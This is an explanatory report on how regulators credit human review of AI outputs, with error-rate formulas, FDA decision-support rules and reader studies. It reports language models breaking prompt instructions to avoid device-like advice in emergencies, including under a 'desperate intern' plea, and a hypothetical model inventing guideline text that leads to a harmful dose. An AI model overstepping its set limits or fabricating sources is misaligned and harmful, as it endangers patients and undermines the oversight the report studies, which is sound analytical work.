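# How much risk reduction regulators credit to human review of AI decisions

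## What it means to credit human review, and how to calculate its effect

Human review of AI decisions is a safeguard in which a person examines an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Regulators of medical software, banks and many other users of AI often treat a system as safer, and sometimes regulate it less, because a person reviews its output. Most of their rules include no figure for how much this review reduces risk.

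A program might read a patient's symptoms and recent prescriptions and recommend an antibiotic, which a doctor then reviews and signs. If the program has picked the wrong drug, the doctor may notice and prescribe another, but the doctor may also replace a drug that was right. The value of the review depends on how often each happens. A regulator who relaxes the requirements for the program because a doctor reviews its output has made an assumption about both rates, usually without writing it down.

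Credit means any lighter legal treatment, or lower assessed risk, that a regulator grants because of human review. It takes four forms.

1. Exemption from the rules: the product falls outside the regime altogether. In US law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), sets them out in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The fourth is that the software must let the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.
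2. A lower risk class: the product stays under the law but carries fewer duties. The EU AI Act has a "high-risk" class, and *Article 6* takes some systems out of it. One example would be a program that flags exam marks out of line with a teacher's usual marking, provided its maker does not intend it to replace or influence the teacher's finished assessment "without proper human review". The opening is narrow. The law blog Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement generally "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.
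3. Acceptance as a required safeguard: the law demands review and counts it among the measures that reduce risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's text on this. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight is there to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist after the Act's other requirements.
4. A numerical factor: an analyst divides the risk by a stated number. If a plant operator responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, an engineer might count the operator as cutting the accident rate tenfold.

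Only the numerical factor measures how much the reviewer reduces risk, but it can also be used to test the other forms of credit. This risk reduction factor is the error rate without review divided by the error rate with it, so a factor of 10 means that one tenth of the errors remain. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are taken into account. If a regulator exempts a product because of a reviewer whose factor is 1, the exemption rests on review that does not reduce the error rate.

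### The error rate after review

Two rates describe the reviewer. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI system's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. Replacing an error with a different wrong answer does not count. The wrong override rate, f, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. An override is any decision to depart from the AI system's output, so catches are overrides too.

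Let e be the AI system's own error rate. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and misses e(1 − c). The system is right on the remaining 1 − e of its outputs, and the reviewer spoils (1 − e)f. Adding the errors missed to the errors added gives:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of errors (c) and makes 1% of correct outputs wrong (f). These numbers are illustrative, but experiments with clinicians have measured actual rates. If the AI system errs 5% of the time, 10,000 outputs contain 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 300 of them and misses 200, but also introduces errors into 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs. That leaves 295 errors, or 2.95%, which is a risk reduction factor of about 1.7.

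Suppose the same reviewer checks 10,000 outputs from a better system that errs 1% of the time. They miss 40 of the 100 errors and make 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs wrong, which adds 99 errors. The total is now 139, so review has raised the error rate from 1% to 1.39%.

Review helps only if the result is smaller than e, which means that (1 − e)f must be smaller than ec: the reviewer has to add fewer errors than he or she removes. The break-even point is where the two are equal. Dividing both sides by ef gives:

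c/f = (1 − e)/e

For the reviewer above, c/f is 60. The last column of the table shows the ratio each system demands.

| AI error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after review | Risk reduction factor | c/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.00% | 0.90% | 4.90% | 2.0 | 9 |
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% | 1.7 | 19 |
| 2% | 0.80% | 0.98% | 1.78% | 1.1 | 49 |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.39% | 0.72 | 99 |
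| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.00% | 1.04% | 0.10 | 999 |

This reviewer stops being useful when the AI error rate drops to about 1.6%. If the AI makes one error in a thousand outputs, review multiplies the errors by ten, even though the reviewer leaves 99 of every 100 correct outputs alone.

Large risk reduction factors are hard to reach. A reviewer who never spoils a correct answer must catch 90% of the AI system's errors to reduce the error rate by a factor of 10. If the reviewer spoils 1% of correct answers (f = 1%) and the AI system has a 5% error rate, the factor is only 5.3 even when the reviewer catches every error.

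Human review can also reduce errors by a respectable factor and still leave a lot of harm. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), reports that a later audit found 93% of the program's automated accusations wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human reviewer took part. If the two groups of cases were comparable, review reduced the error rate by a factor of about 2.1, but we can't tell whether they were from the percentages alone.

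Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both halves of the formula on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They compared the answers of Anthropic's Sonnet model with the plurality answers of three paid raters. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. If the raters' answers had replaced Sonnet's, c would have been about 37% and f about 24%, a ratio of 1.5, below the 1.9 needed to break even. The raters were almost as accurate as Sonnet, but the replacement would still have raised the error rate slightly, to 37.5%. The study did not test review itself, because the raters saw no AI answers, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a screening model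 scored below 70%.

An AI system's accuracy figures don't include c or f, so measuring them requires observing reviewers at work. In a reader study, clinicians read the same cases with and without an AI aid, and researchers compare the results. A planted-error test inserts known errors into a reviewer's work and counts how many the reviewer catches. Bank supervisors instead ask for effective challenge, which is critical analysis of a model by independent experts with the standing to get it changed. This can lower e, but it doesn't produce a catch rate because the experts examine the model rather than each decision.

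Any firm can count overrides, but the override rate alone doesn't show how much review reduces errors. A rate of zero is informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as someone who is not reviewing. A rate above zero is ambiguous because it includes both correct and mistaken overrides. In the 5% case, our reviewer overrides 3.95% of outputs, and about three in four of those overrides are right. In the 1% case, the reviewer overrides 1.59% of outputs, and only about three in eight of those overrides are right.

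### Why a better AI system makes useful review harder

Part of the answer is that as e falls, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. *Human oversight of AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the example of an imaginary program, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while human doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If the doctors ignored DocBot and decided every case afresh, the error rate would double, from 10% to 20%. So they should mostly defer to DocBot and override it only when they have good grounds. But to do that, they have to recognise its mistakes even though they are, on average, worse at the task.

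If the user chooses badly which advice to accept, the user and the decision aid together can even be less accurate than either alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example of a user who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 70% of the time. Depending on how the user chooses, the combination can be right only 55% of the time.

c also varies with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. FDA calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission, and it expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent. The EU AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It makes the modest requirement that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain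 aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

Shi and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this. When raters could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong dropped from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so anyone looking only at the total would have missed the loss of nearly half the catches. The comparison is observational, so seeing the answers may not explain all of the difference.

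In the formula, c and f both fall when the reviewer defers to the AI and both rise when the reviewer is suspicious of it. Gaube and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as signal detection, a model from psychology of how people look for cues against a noisy background. In that model, a reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also spoil more good answers. To improve on one without doing worse on the other, the reviewer needs better information, more skill or more time.

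A reviewer may also have sensible reasons to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model checked AI-written drafts. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking every line was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. When the model was told the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that threshold. This is evidence only about AI reviewers, but a busy person who knows that the system is almost always right faces the same trade-off, and if that person stops checking, c goes to zero.

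The obvious remedy is to review only selected outputs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves, for the simple case in which the reviewer decides afresh, that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model is. The reviewer should therefore get cases where the model is weak. If half the errors of the earlier AI system with a 1% error rate fall among the 5% of outputs it is least confident about, the error rate in that group is 10%, and c/f needs to exceed only 9. If our reviewer checks only that group, the overall error rate drops to about 0.75%, whereas checking everything raised it to 1.39%.

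This works only if something can identify the weak cases. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-AI pairing. Even the best routing policy for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the human or the AI for every case.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error equal weight. Crootof and colleagues point out that false positives and false negatives often differ in seriousness, and weighting them can change whether review appears to help. Suppose an AI error does ten units of harm and an error added by the reviewer does one. At a 1% error rate, 10,000 outputs do 1,000 units of harm without review. With review, the 40 missed errors do 400 units and the 99 added errors do 99, for a total of 499. Review raises the number of errors from 100 to 139 but roughly halves the harm. A regulator could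 reasonably credit review on that basis, but would have to state the weights, and in some settings an error added by the reviewer does more harm than an AI error.

A single catch rate can also hide how few of the dangerous errors a reviewer catches. Suppose 80% of a system's errors are obvious slips, of which the reviewer catches 70%, and the other 20% are dangerous omissions, of which the reviewer catches only 20%. The overall catch rate is still 60%, the same as in the worked cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals set a separate, tighter ceiling for serious harm before they adopt a tool.

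A subtler problem is that the person may miss the same cases as the machine, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. In a constructed example from the same paper, a hospital tests a clinician and a model separately on 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong on 8.0% of cases, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician is therefore right on 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, so using the clinician's overall accuracy of 90.5% as the catch rate would overstate it. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, about half the actual figure.

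Real data also show overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated, quite strongly on forecasting questions and more modestly in survey experiments. A reviewer's general competence is therefore poor evidence for c. The catch rate has to be measured on cases the AI system gets wrong, while the reviewer can see the system's output.

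### Reasons for review other than catching errors

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill, only one of which is correcting errors. A person can give reasons, so that someone who loses a job or a parole hearing can decide whether to contest the decision. A person can also take over when the system fails, or slow it enough for others to intervene. Some European legal scholars think that letting a machine make a significant decision about someone treats that person as an object, and that human review protects their dignity. Other roles are more mundane, such as protecting the reviewer's own job.

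A catch rate measures none of this. A legislature might knowingly accept a few more errors so that every applicant can put their case to a person, and the break-even condition would not count against that choice. But a reviewer who serves one of these purposes does not necessarily reduce errors. Patients may wrongly assume otherwise. In-Mind reports strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that the person reduces the risk.

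Human review can similarly misplace accountability. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer can fairly answer for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A reviewer who lacks these may be blamed anyway. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, in which the nearest human bears the liability and the people who designed, bought and deployed the system avoid it.

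## US decision-support software: exempt if a clinician can review the basis

The US exemption for clinical decision-support software is the largest credit a regulator can give human review. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that qualifies is not a "device", so its developer can sell it without FDA clearance or approval.

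To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in the U.S. Code:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
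3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease (the recommendation criterion).
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient (the review criterion).

Software that analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because those readings count as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. AI that reads scans is also a device, however carefully a radiologist checks its output, and usually needs FDA review before sale. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device as well, since the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

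Congress based the review criterion on the developer's intent. Under that wording, a product can qualify even if most clinicians accept its recommendations without reviewing the basis, as long as the developer designed and labelled it for clinicians who would review it.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can end a product's exemption and regulate it as a device after finding that its use is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding and its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. The factors to weigh include whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed. The government therefore has to show that an exempt product is dangerous, whereas the developer of a regulated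 device may have to show that it is safe before selling it.

### What FDA wants the clinician to see

FDA explains how it reads the criteria in guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the review criterion in some other way. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

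- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data it requires
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

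This could raise the catch rate, since a doctor who learns that the validation studies enrolled few people over 80 can be warier of a recommendation for an 85-year-old patient. FDA also wants the software to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader.

Software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion because, in FDA's view, the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts can avoid enforcement. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is a device that FDA intends to oversee. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. FDA has not defined "time-critical", so developers whose products fall between these examples have to guess whether the term applies.

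In its guidance, FDA asks developers for very little evidence about the clinician. It says they "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether their product meets the review criterion, but it does not identify those cases or set a pass mark. A usability test could show that clinicians can find and understand the information. FDA does not ask how often they then reject wrong recommendations or override correct ones, and it sets no minimum accuracy for the software.

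### What changed from 2022 to 2026

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from September 2022. The table compares it with the earlier FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
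| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | FDA no longer rules scores out, and its examples include some that escape enforcement |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the recommendation and review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the recommendation criterion | Discussed under the review criterion |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include logic or methods |
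| Usability testing | Developers "may need" it in some cases | The same |

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, and law firms describe it differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says such software can now count as non-device software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says FDA has not changed its reading of the statute and is only declining to enforce it. The text supports Covington. The antibiotic program from the start of this report, which recommends one drug for a doctor to consider, is one of FDA's examples. It benefits from a policy that FDA could withdraw without an act of Congress.

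Covington also notes that FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". When a program makes a mistake, such as recommending the wrong antibiotic, some other option was the appropriate one, so the condition for leniency isn't met in exactly the cases where the doctor's review matters.

The firms also disagree about automation bias. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, "walking back these factors". Cooley reports that FDA moved the discussion of automation bias to the review criterion. Cooley is right on this point, since FDA kept the definition, the two types of error and the warning about urgent decisions in nearly the same words.

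FDA's 2026 guidance drops a warning from the 2022 version that a clinician who sees one answer, rather than a list of options, is "more likely to accept a single output as correct". If that is right, clinicians catch a smaller share of errors in products that give one answer, and these are the products for which FDA has now relaxed enforcement. FDA cites no new experiment to justify the change. Its only source on automation bias in either version is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which it cited in 2022 for the claim about single answers and in 2026 for the definition of automation bias. Cooley also criticises this thin sourcing, but as a poor basis for restricting software that doctors could use in urgent decisions.

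The old rule may not have protected patients much. According to Covington, developers seemed to have to offer a list of options in every scenario, even when only one made clinical sense. Adding bad options to a good one is not obviously safer. A list of three candidate answers also did not seem to help Shi and colleagues' raters, who were not clinicians, spot the AI's errors.

The change on urgent decisions is mostly in the wording, and software for such decisions remains a device. The text of 6 January still contained a line under the recommendation criterion that excluded urgent uses. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) suggested two days later that this might be an oversight, and FDA deleted the reference to urgent uses on 29 January.

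### How the same kind of program can be exempt or regulated

Two examples in the guidance show what the review criterion requires. FDA treats a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient as exempt, but treats one that ranks treatments for a patient with depression as a device. Both programs rank the options by analysing outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. In both cases the decision is not urgent, and the doctor can see which inputs the program used.

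The two programs differ in what they provide with the list. The chemotherapy program gives the oncologist the full study reports, briefly summarizes the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. It also includes the warnings and contraindications from the drugs' labels. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies, or include the warnings. If its developer added this material, the program would meet the review criterion by FDA's reasoning, even if its ranking algorithm and error rate stayed the same.

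Whether the added material reduces errors depends on how many doctors read it. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor who reads the matched studies catches 60% of the program's errors and a doctor who doesn't catches 20%. If one doctor in ten reads them, the average catch rate is 24%. If the program is wrong 5% of the time and doctors wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs, the final error rate is 4.75%, a risk reduction factor of 1.05. If eight in ten read them, the catch rate is 52% and the factor is about 1.5, but the program would be exempt in both cases.

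A third program in the guidance recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and gives doctors a summary of its performance. The program is still a device, because doctors don't learn enough about its inputs, which variables drove a recommendation, or whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate. A mediocre program could therefore be exempt if its developer explained it fully, even when a better program with too little explanation is not.

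### The case for the exemption

The main argument for the exemption is that a licensed professional is already responsible for the decision. Doctors have always consulted textbooks, guidelines and colleagues, and FDA does not clear any of these. A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline, and shows the guideline, does something similar but faster. The "learned intermediary" doctrine in US product liability law rests on a related idea. Under it, a drug maker's duty is to warn the prescribing doctor, whom the courts presume able to weigh the risks for the patient.

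Much of the exempt software also seems low-risk. FDA's examples include reminders about breast cancer screening, alerts about duplicate tests and warnings that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta-blockers. Reviewing every such tool before sale would cost a lot and probably prevent little harm.

This argument does not cover the whole exemption, because none of the four criteria depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs can qualify as easily as a screening reminder. A viewpoint article, *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*, recalls early criticism that the requirements were not always proportionate to risk. FDA's 2019 draft guidance borrowed an international risk framework to address this. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) reports that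 FDA then abandoned the framework, along with the distinction between software that "informs" care and software that "drives" it.

Supporters also worry about innovation. They objected that the 2022 guidance was narrower than Congress intended. According to Covington, the critics included the chairman of the Senate health committee. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, worried that developers would deliberately limit what their products could do to avoid uncertainty over costly regulation. Marty Makary, the commissioner who issued the 2026 version, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

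The best argument for the exemption may be that the software should be compared with a doctor deciding unaided. The risk reduction factor starts instead from the software alone, though few people propose letting a decision-support program prescribe by itself. If doctors make fewer errors with the program than without it, delaying its sale harms patients, even if the doctors catch few of its mistakes. That would justify making the program available without showing that the doctor's review had made it safe. However, a developer doesn't have to show that doctors make fewer errors with the program to qualify for the exemption.

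### The case against: being able to review is not reviewing

Critics can accept that doctors are competent and still object that FDA credits the opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice without requiring evidence that doctors do so. In the chemotherapy example, FDA says the oncologist "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the clinical studies, but it doesn't ask anyone to check this. FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because the clinician has too little time, but a busy doctor may have too little time for routine ones as well. FDA also doesn't ask for experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice to measure how much of it they catch.

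Generative AI strengthens the objection because it can produce a convincing basis that is false. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) describes a hypothetical 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg, has poor kidney function and needs the blood thinner apixaban. The drug's label recommends a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three conditions on age, weight and kidney function. This patient meets all three, but a language model recommends 5 mg and supports it with invented guideline text. A busy doctor finds the rationale plausible and approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

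Xu gives three reasons why large language models fail the review criterion. A model's real basis is a long series of probability calculations that no doctor can inspect, and an explanation it writes afterwards is just more output. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. It also usually presents one confident answer, which hides how uncertain the calculation was.

The argument about probability calculations is probably too broad. A doctor can check a dose against the label without knowing how a model arrived at it, and FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a developer may describe to users. The problem with citations is more serious because the check fails unless the doctor opens the source. In Xu's case, the doctor could have found the error by reading the label, but nobody used that information. The review criterion leaves this gap open because it requires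 only that a doctor be able to review the basis.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That position is hard to reconcile with an exemption that relies on the clinician to judge the software's recommendations, although the groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability and are talking about regulated devices rather than exempt software.

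### Whether language models stay within the criteria

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether instructions could keep a general-purpose model within the exemption. The study used a prompt based on FDA's 2022 guidance to instruct GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support the clinician's judgment and not to give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in urgent cases. It then tested the models with requests for advice in five medical specialties, repeating each request five times.

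For questions about preventive care, every final answer stayed within the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies such as sepsis and cardiac arrest, GPT-4 broke the rules by giving device-like advice in all 25 of its answers, and Llama-3 did so in 13 of 25. When the researchers added a plea from a "desperate intern", the counts were 20 and 9. All of the advice was clinically appropriate.

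Both models date from May 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations would not make these answers exempt, because they concerned emergencies. The test covered the recommendation criterion and urgent use but not the review criterion, because the prompt did not mention showing the basis for the advice and no clinicians took part. It shows that a chatbot's status is hard to determine in advance, since the same model can give exempt advice about a vaccination and then device-like advice about a stroke.

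The 2026 guidance barely addresses AI and does not explain how a clinician-facing chatbot could qualify. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. FDA stresses that the paper proposes no policy change. The paper sketches a way to assess risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The four exemption criteria have no equivalent of the second scale.

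The discussion paper does not change the exemption. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks FDA not to apply them to software outside the legal definition of a device. Under that approach, a generative AI tool that met the four criteria would not undergo the new risk assessment, however serious the harm from a wrong answer. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

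## US clearance of image-reading AI: testing the clinician and the device together

Software that analyses medical images cannot use the decision-support exemption, so its developer usually needs FDA authorization before selling it. For some of this software, FDA requires evidence that clinicians perform better when they use it, which it does not require for exempt programs. For other kinds, FDA requires evidence only about the software itself and the speed of the workflow, even though a clinician reads the same images.

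### Classes, clearance and special controls

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, as FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) summarises. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with FDA. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements FDA writes for one type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III devices sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and FDA knows too little about them to write adequate controls. They need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

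Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k). The developer notifies FDA and waits for it to find the device "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale.

A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the developer can file a De Novo request asking FDA to create a new type in class I or II. FDA then writes the controls for that type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. FDA used this process for software that reorders a radiologist's reading queue, placing it in class II in February 2018 at a company's request and codifying the type in January 2020 (FDA, 2020). That same day, FDA moved software that marks suspicious areas of an image from class III down to class II.

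### What FDA asks of four kinds of software

The special controls for radiology software are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as are those for retinal screening.

| Type | What the software does | What the clinician does | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image analyzer (892.2070) | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Interprets the image | Readers perform better with the device |
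| Detection and diagnosis software (892.2090) | Locates and characterises findings such as fractures | Makes the diagnosis | Readers detect or diagnose better with the device, plus results for the device alone |
| Triage and notification software (892.2080) | Alerts clinicians to urgent images, without marking them | Reads every image as usual | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent images, plus results for the device alone |
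| Retinal diagnostic software (886.1100) | Screens photographs of the eye for disease | The rule requires no review of the result | Accuracy in realistic use, variation between users and cameras, and a human factors test of the training |

The two detection rules make the clinician part of what FDA tests. For detection and diagnosis software, the test readers must also resemble the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. Neither rule explicitly requires a reader study, since both list standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable". But it is hard to see how a developer could show that readers improve without observing them.

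These rules set no minimum accuracy for the device alone. A developer can report mediocre standalone results and still get clearance if readers do better with the device than without it. This is one way the clinician's presence lowers the requirement, since the developer doesn't have to show that the software would be safe unsupervised.

The clinician's presence lowers the requirement much further for triage software. If an algorithm outlines bleeding in brain scans for the radiologist, the developer has to show that radiologists find more bleeds or diagnose them better. If it only moves scans with suspected bleeding up the queue, the developer has to show that it is accurate enough to triage effectively and that urgent scans get read sooner, or a similar benefit. Under the rule, the software must not remove cases from the queue and the standard of care "remains the default option for all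 cases", so FDA is in effect relying on the radiologist to find whatever the software misses.

That reliance is reasonable if the radiologist reads unflagged scans as carefully as before. But a radiologist may take a missing flag as a sign that the scan is normal, read it less carefully, and miss a finding. The required tests would not show this error of omission. FDA restricts triage software's display to triage and notification, which removes misleading outlines but does not address this problem.

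Triage can also delay the cases it misses. Suppose each scan takes ten minutes to read, and a patient with a bleed the software missed is third in the queue. The radiologist would normally reach that scan after 20 minutes, but if the software flags two scans from further back, the wait becomes 40 minutes. FDA's example of a success measure is the time to review of "prioritized images", which excludes this patient's wait.

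In retinal screening, FDA can't rely on a reviewer, so it asks for evidence of the accuracy of the result the patient receives. It cleared one retinal screening product, EyeArt, in August 2020 (FDA, 2020). The developer of this type of software must report sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it identifies), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and the reliability of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals. The testing has to reflect the conditions in which people will use the device. A triage developer, by contrast, can point to a radiologist who will look at the image again.

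Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. That total does not show how many reader studies or human factors tests FDA reviewed, because it covers different types of software with different evidence requirements.

### How a reader study works

A typical reader study for a cancer-detection device runs as follows.

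1. The developer collects images from patients whose true diagnosis it knows, for example from a biopsy or later follow-up. It includes far more cancers than a clinic would see. If five in every thousand people screened have cancer, an ordinary sample would need 20,000 people to supply 100 cancers.
2. It recruits clinicians who resemble the intended users.
3. Each clinician reads the images without the device and records what looks suspicious, where it is and how suspicious it looks.
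4. Each clinician reads the same images with the device's output. Some studies show the output immediately after the unaided reading. Others separate the two readings by several weeks, so that memories fade, and let half the clinicians start with the device.
5. Statisticians compare the two sets of readings. They may compare sensitivity and specificity, or a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the cancers found against the false alarms raised as the reader's threshold for suspicion changes. Their calculations have to allow for differences between readers as well as between cases.
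6. The device succeeds if the aided readings are better, on a measure chosen in advance, by more than chance would explain.

Reader studies provide much stronger evidence than FDA requires for exempt decision-support software. If a device distracts radiologists more than it helps them, a good reader study should reveal it. But a reader study compares a doctor using the device with a doctor alone, while the risk reduction factor compares a doctor using the device with the device alone. One comparison can show an improvement while the other shows a decline.

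### Why the average can hide missed errors

In a hypothetical example, a device detects 90 of 100 cancers. Readers look at all 100, first unaided and then with the device.

| | Found among the 90 the device gets right | Found among the 10 the device misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers | 74 (82%) | 6 (60%) | 80 |
| Aided readers | 86 (96%) | 2 (20%) | 88 |
| Device alone | 90 (100%) | 0 | 90 |

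Total detection rises from 80 to 88 cancers, because the readers gain 12 and lose 4. Patients in this sample benefit overall, and the study would look like a success. But the readers now find only 20% of the cancers that the device misses, down from 60%. The total would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know whether radiologists catch the device's mistakes.

The device alone misses 10 cancers, while the aided readers miss 12. Among patients with cancer, the readers' catch rate is 20% and their wrong override rate is 4 out of 90, or about 4.4%. Human review therefore raises the error rate from 10% to 12%, a risk reduction factor of 0.83. Review might still be worthwhile if the readers dismissed many of the device's false alarms in healthy patients, whom the example leaves out. A study that reported only the improvement over unaided readers would not show whether review was worthwhile.

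The low catch rate matters most when the device gets worse. Suppose a hospital uses different scanners and the device finds only 70 of 100 cancers there. If the readers defer to it as much as before, they will find about 67 of those 70 and 6 of the other 30, or 73 in total. Unaided, they would find 80, assuming the new scanners don't make the images harder for people to read. So a device that helped readers find eight more cancers in the study would lead them to find seven fewer in this hospital. On these assumptions, the benefit disappears once the device detects fewer than about 79% of cancers.

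A developer could check for this with data it already has, by reporting the aided results separately for cases the device got right and cases it got wrong. FDA's rules require sub-analyses, but their examples, such as lesion characteristics, patient demographics and imaging equipment, don't include whether the device was right.

A separate figure for how often readers catch the device's errors would often be imprecise. Catching 2 errors out of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 3% to 56%. Adding readers would help only partly, because they would all read the same ten cancers. The developer would do better to search a larger archive for more cases that the device gets wrong.

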